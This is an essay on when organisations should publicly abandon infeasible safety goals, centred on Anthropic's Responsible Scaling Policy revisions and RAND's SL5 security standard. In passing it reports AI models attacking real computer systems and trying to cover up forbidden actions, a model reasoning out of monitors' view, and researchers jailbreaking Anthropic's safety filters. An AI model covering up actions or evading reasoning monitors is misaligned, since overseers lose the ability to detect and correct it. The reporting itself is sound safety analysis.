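# When to publicly abandon a safety goal that looks infeasible

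## A public safety goal and the decision to drop it

A public safety goal is a level of protection that an organisation tells outsiders it will reach. A health ministry may promise to eliminate a disease by a certain year, or an artificial intelligence (AI) company may promise to keep the risk of catastrophe from its systems below some acceptable level. Organisations tend to set such goals early, before anyone knows what meeting them will take, and some later doubt that they can meet them.

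An organisation that doubts it can meet a safety goal can make an orderly reversal, dropping the goal at a time of its own choosing, with reasons, before the goal binds. A goal binds once meeting it requires something the organisation would not otherwise do, such as withholding a product. If the organisation instead keeps the goal and waits, the goal may turn out to be reachable. But waiting can also end in a forced reversal, where the organisation drops the goal because events leave no time or no acceptable alternative.

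Keeping a goal in force has drawbacks in each period, which are offset by any good the goal still does. If the goal still spurs useful work, the net drawbacks may be small, or the good may even outweigh them, and then there is little reason to hurry. Waiting also has option value because the organisation can decide later, after learning more. A reversal may also make others less likely to believe the organisation's later statements.

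### Work, commitment and announcement

"Abandoning" a goal can mean three different acts. An organisation can stop working towards the stated level of protection, drop its commitment to take a particular action if it falls short, or announce publicly that it has done either. Engineers can keep working towards a level of protection that their managers have stopped promising. A company can also stop the work but leave the promise on its website, so that outsiders continue to rely on work that has ended.

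Commitments also differ in how far they depend on other people. A unilateral commitment is a promise to act regardless of what others do. Such a promise is awkward for a company with rivals, because they may take whatever it gives up. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, dropped a commitment to pause AI development if its safeguards fell short. Many people had understood that commitment to be unilateral.

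### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its AI models, meaning harms on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability (a capability threshold), the policy called for stronger safeguards. For instance, if a model's biology knowledge could help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would need better defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

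Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what more capable models would be like.

Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready in time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk to an acceptable level. The commitment was qualified by an escape clause, a condition stated in advance under which an organisation may set a commitment aside, and people still dispute how firm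 it was.

Anthropic has since said that, when it set the goal, it recognised that some of the later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It hoped that by the time its models were capable enough to need them, the danger would be obvious to everyone and governments would help. The goal's feasibility therefore depended from the start on government action, which Anthropic could influence but not guarantee.

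Anthropic revised the policy three times over the next two years without touching the commitment to pause, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records:

- In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research itself. It also replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was still well short of each threshold, and lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late.
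- In March 2025 it split the AI research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower line if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper line if it could dramatically accelerate progress.
- In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

That same month Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. This is a weaker finding than that the risk was high.

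The thresholds for AI research were also becoming hard to judge. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would have liked.

### What Anthropic removed, kept and added in version 3.0

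Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the wording about not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this removed the implication that Anthropic would stop if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic also removed the series of future ASLs and the lower AI research threshold, along with its promise that once a model crossed that threshold, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. And it stopped promising security good enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing its models. Anthropic now recommends that standard, roughly level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, to the whole industry.

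Anthropic weakened its promise about safeguards it had not yet built, but kept the safeguards already in force. It committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. It also kept a senior officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

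The additions fall under three headings. The industry-wide recommendations list, for each threshold, what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do and what it plans to do itself. The two differ most for AI that can automate research. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing their models won't make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is a list of projects: ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems search for problems, and systematic checks of how Claude behaves. Anthropic expects to lead the industry but declines to guarantee how safe AI that advanced would be.

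Anthropic also published the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of smaller, nonbinding goals for its own safety work. It grades its progress publicly and does not have to pause if it misses a goal. Anthropic had just lowered one goal because it looked unreachable, but it said it would "strive to avoid" lowering the new ones simply because it could not achieve them.

The last addition is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company goes ahead with risky models partly because competitors' models are just as risky, it must explain that reasoning, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI systems acting on aims their developers did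 not intend, breaks the case for safety into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The section later lists ways the claims could fail, including that those capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes. This is more than the old policy required Anthropic to publish, but it is still mostly self-assessment, as Williams and Freund object, because version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on extremely capable models.

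### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, the evidence of risk was ambiguous. Models would approach a threshold, but no one could show that they had crossed it, so the evidence made a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards the policy would require at higher levels were very hard for one company to put in place alone. RAND describes its top security level, level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

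Anthropic also described an alternative it had rejected, which was to fill in the largely blank ASL-4 and ASL-5 with safeguards that were easy to meet. That would have formally kept the commitment without requiring an announcement. Anthropic judged that it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy, and chose to acknowledge the problem before its models reached those levels.

That makes the February change an orderly reversal by the definition above. The new policy describes the situation Anthropic feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, and concedes that it "has not yet arisen". Anthropic publicly gave up the commitment but says it continued the work, and there is some evidence for this. By April it had launched the security research projects promised in the Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, almost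 three months early, the company met another goal by developing an in-house method of attacking its own filters that does at least as well as its outside testers. Anthropic chose these goals to be achievable, though, so meeting them is weaker evidence than progress on the old ones would have been.

### The policy since February 2026

Version 3.4 has been in effect since 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it last updated its policy page on 2 December. None of the four revisions since February restores the commitment to pause.

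Version 3.1, of 2 April, is the revision most relevant here. Readers had asked for clarity, and Anthropic spelled out that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not call for a pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, where it had cut material from a public Risk Report, but it now had to show the uncut report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

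Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI research, which it has reworded twice since February and admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". It now counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in part because of automated research.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering. Anthropic based the finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the equivalent line would have been understood to require a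 pause or slowdown. But the old line applied to a model Anthropic already had, while an expectation can satisfy the new one, so the declaration doesn't establish that the old commitment would have bound the company in November. It might well have come close to doing so, less than nine months after Anthropic dropped it.

At the end of that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he argued for slowing it down and said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. He presented the company's recent steps as voluntary.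 A company can pause without a prior commitment, but outsiders need one if they are to count on the pause in advance.

### Why not wait until the last moment?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives the fullest defence of the timing in an essay. He helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pressing for the change a month later. The essay is therefore an insider's defence of his own work, and he writes that the views in it are his, not the company's.

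Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the move away from implied unilateral commitments the biggest change in the new version, but his emphasis differs a little from Anthropic's. He mainly wanted to correct faults in the policy's design, and he does not attribute the change to any recent shock. He did not think the catastrophic risk from the AI systems of the day was high, and he did not see the poor prospects for regulation as new. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy from the start if he had known how hard people would find it to accept later revisions.

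Karnofsky also answers a question from critics: why not wait until the last possible moment, "in case the more ambitious risk mitigations ended up working out"? The question is a good one. In February 2026 no model had yet triggered the requirements that Anthropic thought it could not meet, and security or alignment research might still have produced a surprise. Karnofsky replies that the change was urgent and that he wished it had come much sooner. Whether he is right turns on four considerations, which apply to any organisation in Anthropic's position:

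- The option value of waiting, set against the holding cost. A company that keeps its goal can still benefit from a technical advance or a change of government policy. Karnofsky contends that the old policy was meanwhile distorting Anthropic's safety work and its risk assessments every day.
- The credibility cost. Any reversal may lead people to discount what the organisation promises next, and the size of the loss may depend on whether the reversal comes early, with an explanation, or late.
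- The danger of a forced reversal. The critics' plan assumes that an organisation can see the last possible moment coming and still act well when it arrives. Karnofsky thought that the moment might arrive fairly soon.
- What competitors and regulators infer. An early reversal may tell rivals that they can relax too, or tell governments that companies cannot manage the risk without them. Karnofsky expected a last-minute change to send rivals a much worse signal than a principled revision.

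## When a goal counts as infeasible

Karnofsky's case for an early change depends on the judgement that Anthropic could not have met its higher goals in time. Feasibility is the probability of reaching a goal by a certain date, at no more than a certain cost, given what others do. People tend to state it as a yes or no. Suppose engineers think a security standard has a 5 per cent chance of being in place by the end of 2027 and a 60 per cent chance by 2030. The standard is infeasible for a company that needs it in 2027, but a company that can wait until 2030 has a better than even chance of meeting it.

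The odds below which a goal counts as infeasible depend on what people will do in reliance on it. A research team can reasonably pursue a goal with a one-in-ten chance of success. A company that tells the public it will reach a level of protection needs far better odds, because outsiders may skip their own precautions.

The reason for the low chance matters too, since it determines what the organisation should do next:

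- Some goals are technically impossible now, because nobody knows a method that would work at any price. The organisation can pay for research, but it should not promise a date.
- Some are impossible in the time left. A method exists, but the buildings, equipment or trained staff would arrive too late. The organisation should start on whatever takes longest, and either move the date or delay the event that makes the goal necessary.
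- Some are impossible alone but possible together. A company can't search a state's intelligence files when it hires, or stop its rivals from releasing similar products. It can promise to do its part if others do theirs, and ask governments for what only they can supply.
- Some are possible, but at a price nobody will pay. In that case someone has made a choice, and the organisation should publish the price so that others can dispute the choice or offer to share the bill.

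A company that mistakes a shortage of time for a technical barrier won't order the equipment it needs, and one that calls an expensive goal impossible hides a decision that the public might want to contest.

### RAND's highest security level

RAND (2024) called Security Level 5, or SL5, "currently not possible". RAND's scale grades defences against the theft of model weights by the strength of the attacker they should stop. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

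SL5 includes every measure from the lower levels and adds severe ones. A company would keep its weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world. It would supervise everyone with access, and it would make its own software and hardware or buy them from an extremely reliable source. An attacker would have to get through eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4. If a critical system failed, engineers could not plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

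RAND's remark supports only a limited conclusion. RAND left out measures that needed novel research or that might not work, so it was mostly describing things nobody had yet built. The 32 experts it interviewed also disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. And the remark is about SL5, whereas the standard Anthropic gave up in February is closer to SL4.

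Since 2024 the prospects for SL5 have improved somewhat. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together engineers from AI companies, government and data centres. The Task Force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, companies will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

All four obstacles appear in the draft. Secure buildings and chips take years to plan, so a company cannot add them at short notice. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory private, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. Private firms may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has doctored, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that doing so will take breakthroughs.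 The measures would also greatly restrict how a company works. Each store of weights would sit in a single building with a physical limit on outgoing data, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

A company needs all of these at once because, as RAND points out, strong defences in one area do not make up for gaps in another. If vetting, chip design and data screening each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being ready by 2029, the chance of having all three would be 34 per cent.

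Companies also have weak reasons to try. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, says that SL5 is far beyond what private firms can provide, and that each extra layer costs much more than the last while society gets much of the benefit. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In it, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, argues similarly that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm a breach could cause. On both accounts, the remedy is government money as well as government powers.

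Anthropic's view of isolated networks shifted within five months. In May 2026 it was sceptical that they were feasible in the next one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of a study of them from May to September. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by October the company had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolation in the near future. It had done little about the physical security that isolation would also require. The prototypes are far from meeting SL5, but they show how quickly a judgement of infeasibility can become outdated once somebody starts work on the goal.

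SL5 is still out of reach in December 2026, though time, money and cooperation could remove most of the obstacles. Time is the tightest constraint. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepts that a company could reach its security goal by delaying development. He saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed attackers within about two years except to pause development, potentially for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought this a bad idea for Anthropic while its rivals carried on. So the judgment that the goal was infeasible depends largely on what Anthropic would have to give up and how other companies would behave. On Karnofsky's account, Anthropic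 could not both meet the goal and keep up with its competitors, but the commitment to pause was feasible throughout, since a company can always stop.

### The safeguards Anthropic did achieve

By contrast, Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. Karnofsky writes that making its models hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons was an ambitious goal that turned out to be achievable. The main threat was attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise, and one company could develop filters good enough to count as meeting the standard without government help or a change in its rivals' behaviour.

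ASL-3 security is a less clear success. According to Karnofsky, people understood the goal in two ways. Some thought it meant preventing even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met this lower bar even without its most prominent new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic narrowed the standard to the lower bar, so ASL-3 proved feasible partly because it had become less demanding.

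An organisation can make almost any goal feasible by rewording it, and sometimes it should, because the original version may have required something pointless. But anyone who cites a goal as proof that ambitious promises are achievable should check which version the organisation met.

### A research aim dropped without breaking a pledge

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, recently gave up its main aim of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts produce behaviour. In an earlier essay, Amodei had described something like a precise medical scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and he thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

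In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that over the past year the team had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and more urgent work had accumulated. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading that reasoning may miss more. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team was helping to find out why.

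Lindsey argues only that the same researchers can do more good elsewhere while models are advancing this fast, not that full understanding is impossible. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), so the decision is less likely to reflect only something peculiar to Anthropic.

Other researchers disagree. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations of how networks work. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence that seemed to show networks were hopelessly tangled. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition model. Cammarata found that 99 to 100 per cent of them made sense after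 ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons is still some way from understanding a whole network.

If the optimists turn out to be right, Anthropic can easily take up the old aim again. It had told outsiders what its researchers hoped to learn, but had not promised to hold back models until they learned it. A research aim can therefore be much more ambitious than a public safety goal, and an organisation can drop it on much weaker evidence.

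### Who decides that a goal is out of reach?

The people who set a goal are often slow to give it up. When a course of action they chose is going badly, people put more into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a senior finance executive. Half chose which of two company divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. Some students then read that the chosen division had since done well, and others that it had done badly. They all then split a further $20 million between the two divisions.

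Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it go badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The difference is large, but the money was imaginary, and giving more to a struggling division is not always a mistake. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) later pooled the previous 35 years of research and also found that responsibility for the original decision tends to increase escalation.

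An organisation can guard against this by giving the decision to someone who did not set the goal. That would not have helped much at Anthropic, where the person pressing for change was Karnofsky, who had helped to invent this kind of policy.

The opposite bias is probably the greater worry with safety goals. A company pays most of the cost of meeting such a goal, while the public bears much of the harm if the company drops it. The company will therefore refuse to spend more well before the public would want it to stop, and calling the goal infeasible sounds better than admitting it is unwilling to pay. This can happen without anyone lying. When RAND asked its experts about the two highest security levels, they disagreed most about the measures that would do the most damage to productivity, collaboration and culture. Self-interest could explain that pattern, but so could honest doubt about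 whether expensive measures are worth the money.

A company's announcement that a safety goal is infeasible can tell an outsider little. Suppose 100 companies have costly safety goals, half of which are reachable. Half the companies in each group are honest, and the rest will call any costly goal infeasible. All 50 companies with unreachable goals will say so, but so will 25 of the 50 with reachable goals. The announcement is true in 50 of 75 cases, so it should raise an outsider's confidence that the goal is infeasible only from 50 to 67 per cent. If nine in ten companies were honest, it would rise to 91 per cent.

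Outsiders have trouble checking whether a goal is infeasible because they rarely know what a company tried, how hard it tried or what the attempt cost. The absence of a safeguard doesn't show whether the company gave up early or met a real barrier. Many of the best-informed experts also work in the industry. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were on the staff of leading AI companies, and the reviewers it thanked included Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic. Karnofsky recalls assuming in 2023 that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back on goals that weren't. They did know better, but that also makes their objections hard to check.

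Several things would make a finding of infeasibility easier to trust, and the simplest is for the organisation to be specific. Others can test a claim like "We cannot isolate our research network before 2028 without losing a third of our output, unless the government vets our staff", whereas "not currently feasible" is too vague to test.

Outside review would do more, provided the reviewers could see the prototypes and cost estimates. Anthropic now allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request reviews, but only of Risk Reports, and a reviewer could approve one without asking whether the company had given up on a safeguard too soon. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The same objection applies to an argument that a safety goal is infeasible.

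Organisations can also record forecasts. Anthropic does a version of this in its Roadmap, which gives many goals a target date and a level of confidence. It had "moderate confidence" in its automated search for weaknesses in its filters, and finished early. It also had moderate confidence in parts of a goal to keep Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles, and high confidence in the rest. It retired that goal in October after meeting much of it, though it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. Over time, such records let outsiders see whether a company calls goals hard only when they become inconvenient. They would be more useful with numerical probabilities and an independent judge, because "moderate confidence" is compatible with almost any outcome and Anthropic grades itself.

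A company's actions after the announcement are also evidence of whether its doubt is sincere. Anthropic kept working on isolated networks after expressing doubt about them, and soon had results that weakened that doubt. A company looking for an excuse to abandon the goal would have had little reason to run that experiment.

### When the announcement makes itself true

Some goals become infeasible because people say they are. If success depends on several organisations investing at once, each will invest only if it expects enough of the others to. A prominent member of the group can damage that expectation by announcing that the goal is out of reach. Campaigners worry that the same could happen to the 1.5°C climate goal.

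Publicly forecasting that SL5 is out of reach could help make the forecast come true. Chip makers need years to build in new security features, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that AI companies must get involved while the chips are still being planned, because they cannot influence the designs afterwards. If the leading companies announce in 2026 that they don't expect to reach SL5, chip makers will have less reason to include the features, and in 2029 the companies will find that no suitable chips exist. Such chips might have existed if the companies had kept quiet and placed orders.

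Karnofsky observes that, in the present political climate, governments find it much easier to require what AI companies already do than what none of them does yet, and that policymakers care enormously about what is feasible without slowing the industry. If every company calls a safeguard infeasible, none of them practises it, so governments are unlikely to require it. Yet a legal requirement on every company could make the safeguard feasible by removing the fear that rivals will gain. Announcing that a safeguard is infeasible could instead persuade governments that they must step in.

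An organisation that publicly abandons a goal can reduce the danger by saying precisely what it is giving up. Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry, for instance, at least keep the shared goal visible. The organisation can also keep funding the slow preparations, so that the goal stays reachable if others later decide to support it.

An organisation could use the argument for silence to avoid ever admitting failure, but the argument applies only where belief in a goal affects whether it is met. If everyone believed SL5 was feasible and invested accordingly, better chips and buildings would probably follow. Belief would help much less with a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, and keeping quiet about it would mainly leave people relying on protection that isn't coming.

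## What a goal does while it stands

A safety goal that an organisation will probably miss still affects what people do. Engineers choose projects with it in mind, managers use it to defend budgets, and outsiders judge the organisation against it. The holding cost is the drawbacks of keeping the goal for one more period minus the good it still does. When the holding cost is negative, the organisation gains by keeping the goal for that period, even if it is certain to miss it. Any option value from waiting is an additional benefit.

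Whether a public goal adds to a company's useful safety work depends on what would replace the goal. Suppose a company hires eight extra safety engineers because of the goal, and they do useful work. It also moves five existing engineers from useful work to a project that is almost certain to fail. If the company would not otherwise have hired the eight, keeping the goal gains it the work of three engineers on balance. But if it would have hired them for a more modest goal too, keeping the old one loses it the work of five.

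Nobody has figures like these for a real safety goal. Anthropic's policy is still informative, because it contained one goal the company largely met and others it came to think it could not meet.

### What the ASL-3 goal produced

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they should refuse. Researchers prioritized the company's biological and chemical filters largely because of pressure from the policy.

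Building the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that offer Claude to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and did not agree about what was dangerous. But everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it, so the officer responsible for the policy could intervene in decisions across the company. Otherwise, Karnofsky thinks, only some teams would have cared about jailbreaks, and the defences would have been weak because a lot has to go right at once.

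Anthropic also wrote a public report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, says that staff learned where their defences were weakest by gathering the information. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

He is unsure whether all this was worth the effort, and others question how much protection it provided. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a comment on the essay that anyone can jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of work, a small obstacle for someone prepared to build a biological weapon. His example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time. The researchers behind it later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work. They reported the weakness, and Anthropic has since fixed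 it.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the document of that name, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The public goal led Anthropic to build the classifiers, but it did not ensure that anyone would notice when they stopped covering everything they should.

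The goal also had effects outside the company. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first RSP. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and say the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The companies are only a loose coalition, but their policies gave legislators an existing practice to write into law.

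Outsiders could also watch for a definite event, a model crossing a threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect without such thresholds, in which danger could build up slowly with no single moment that would alarm people.

### What the ASL-4 goals did

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach the levels at which the old policy called for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky writes that as staff tried to prepare, the urgency of the ASL-3 effort was gone and the new goals were "daunting and abstract". Staff could either attempt "Hail Marys", long shots that might produce very strong safeguards but would probably waste a lot of resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon because AI progress slowed or governments imposed a pause.

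Improving security bit by bit is useful, and Anthropic now does a good deal of it under its Roadmap. Karnofsky complains that staff could not work well from two lists at once, one of things they could achieve and one of whatever would make the risk very low. The old goals got in the way of the plan he wanted to replace them with, which is one drawback of keeping them.

An achievable goal can also distort priorities. The ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights and on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected the many small, "unsexy" improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. He accepts some of the blame because he stressed weight security in the past.

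His most serious criticism concerns risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require it to pause or slow down, which could do the company extreme damage and, he believed, bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He later explained that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

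Karnofsky adds that people who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to meet its wording while ignoring its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. He presents these as dangers of overreaching and doesn't say that either happened with ASL-4, which was still largely blank and so had little wording to comply with.

Karnofsky is defending his own reform, but he has some support from Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee. Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes, felt "something like mourning or grief" for the first version of the policy, but thinks its approach led to misplaced priorities and distorted incentives and judgement. Thomas is also an insider, though a fairly candid one. He says that he and colleagues showed poor judgement when they presented the commitments as ironclad.

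Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, largely accept its reasons, including the argument about incentives. The incentive follows from attaching a severe penalty to a finding that the company itself must make, so Karnofsky's testimony isn't needed to establish that it exists. His testimony is evidence of how strongly people felt the incentive, and it is the source of the claim that they resisted it.

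Karnofsky also predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to write honestly about risk once a bad finding no longer triggered drastic consequences. Outsiders can roughly check this. In its August report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and was less sure than before that the risk from automated research was low. In November it declared its AI research threshold met. This fits his prediction, but the models had also become more capable, so an honest company would have reported higher risk under the old policy too.

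### Could an outside judge have removed the pressure?

Aysja, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay, drew a different lesson from his account, arguing that if the prospect of a pause creates pressure to misrepresent risk, people should doubt Anthropic's ability to govern itself. Yet Anthropic had responded by committing itself to less. Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this alone does not show a failure of governance. That is true, but organisations that know about such pressure usually take precautions, such as having someone other than the finance director audit the accounts, even if the director is honest.

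One way to address the criticism is to keep the goal but have someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Pressure on Anthropic's staff would then not affect the decision. In his second article on the new policy, Mowshowitz asks why anyone would not want external review.

METR (2026) shows that a reviewer can find weaknesses in a developer's safety argument. In May it published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, having seen some material that was not public. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also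 overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

The miscounted answer presumably helped the company's case, and Anthropic published it in a report alongside the new policy. So dropping the commitment to pause did not by itself make the evidence rigorous. But Anthropic had first judged the same model earlier in February, under the old policy, so we cannot attribute the mistake to either version of the policy.

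Karnofsky gives reasons for caution about compulsory review. A company would struggle to answer an unfair reviewer in public, because the dispute would depend on confidential details. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best able to do the reviews.

More basically, a reviewer has to work with the same uncertain science. METR could draw on several months of experience with a model already in use, but someone deciding whether to stop a release would not have that evidence. If the available evidence were ambiguous, the reviewer would have to either impose a very costly pause on weak grounds or let the model through.

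Outside review would still have relieved much of the pressure that Karnofsky describes, and Anthropic could have tried it before giving up the goal. But it would not have helped the engineers who did not know how to reach ASL-4, so the wasted and aimless work is a better argument for changing the goal than the pressure on risk assessment.

### Research on hard goals

Karnofsky concludes that the best goals are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a five-kilometre race, where he gets a faster time by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

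Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002) reviews 35 years of psychological research on goals. People given a specific, difficult goal did better than people told to do their best, across more than 100 kinds of task. In one field study, logging companies had been losing money because drivers loaded their trucks to only about 60 per cent of the legal weight. When managers set a goal of 94 per cent, loads rose to around 90 per cent within months and stayed there.

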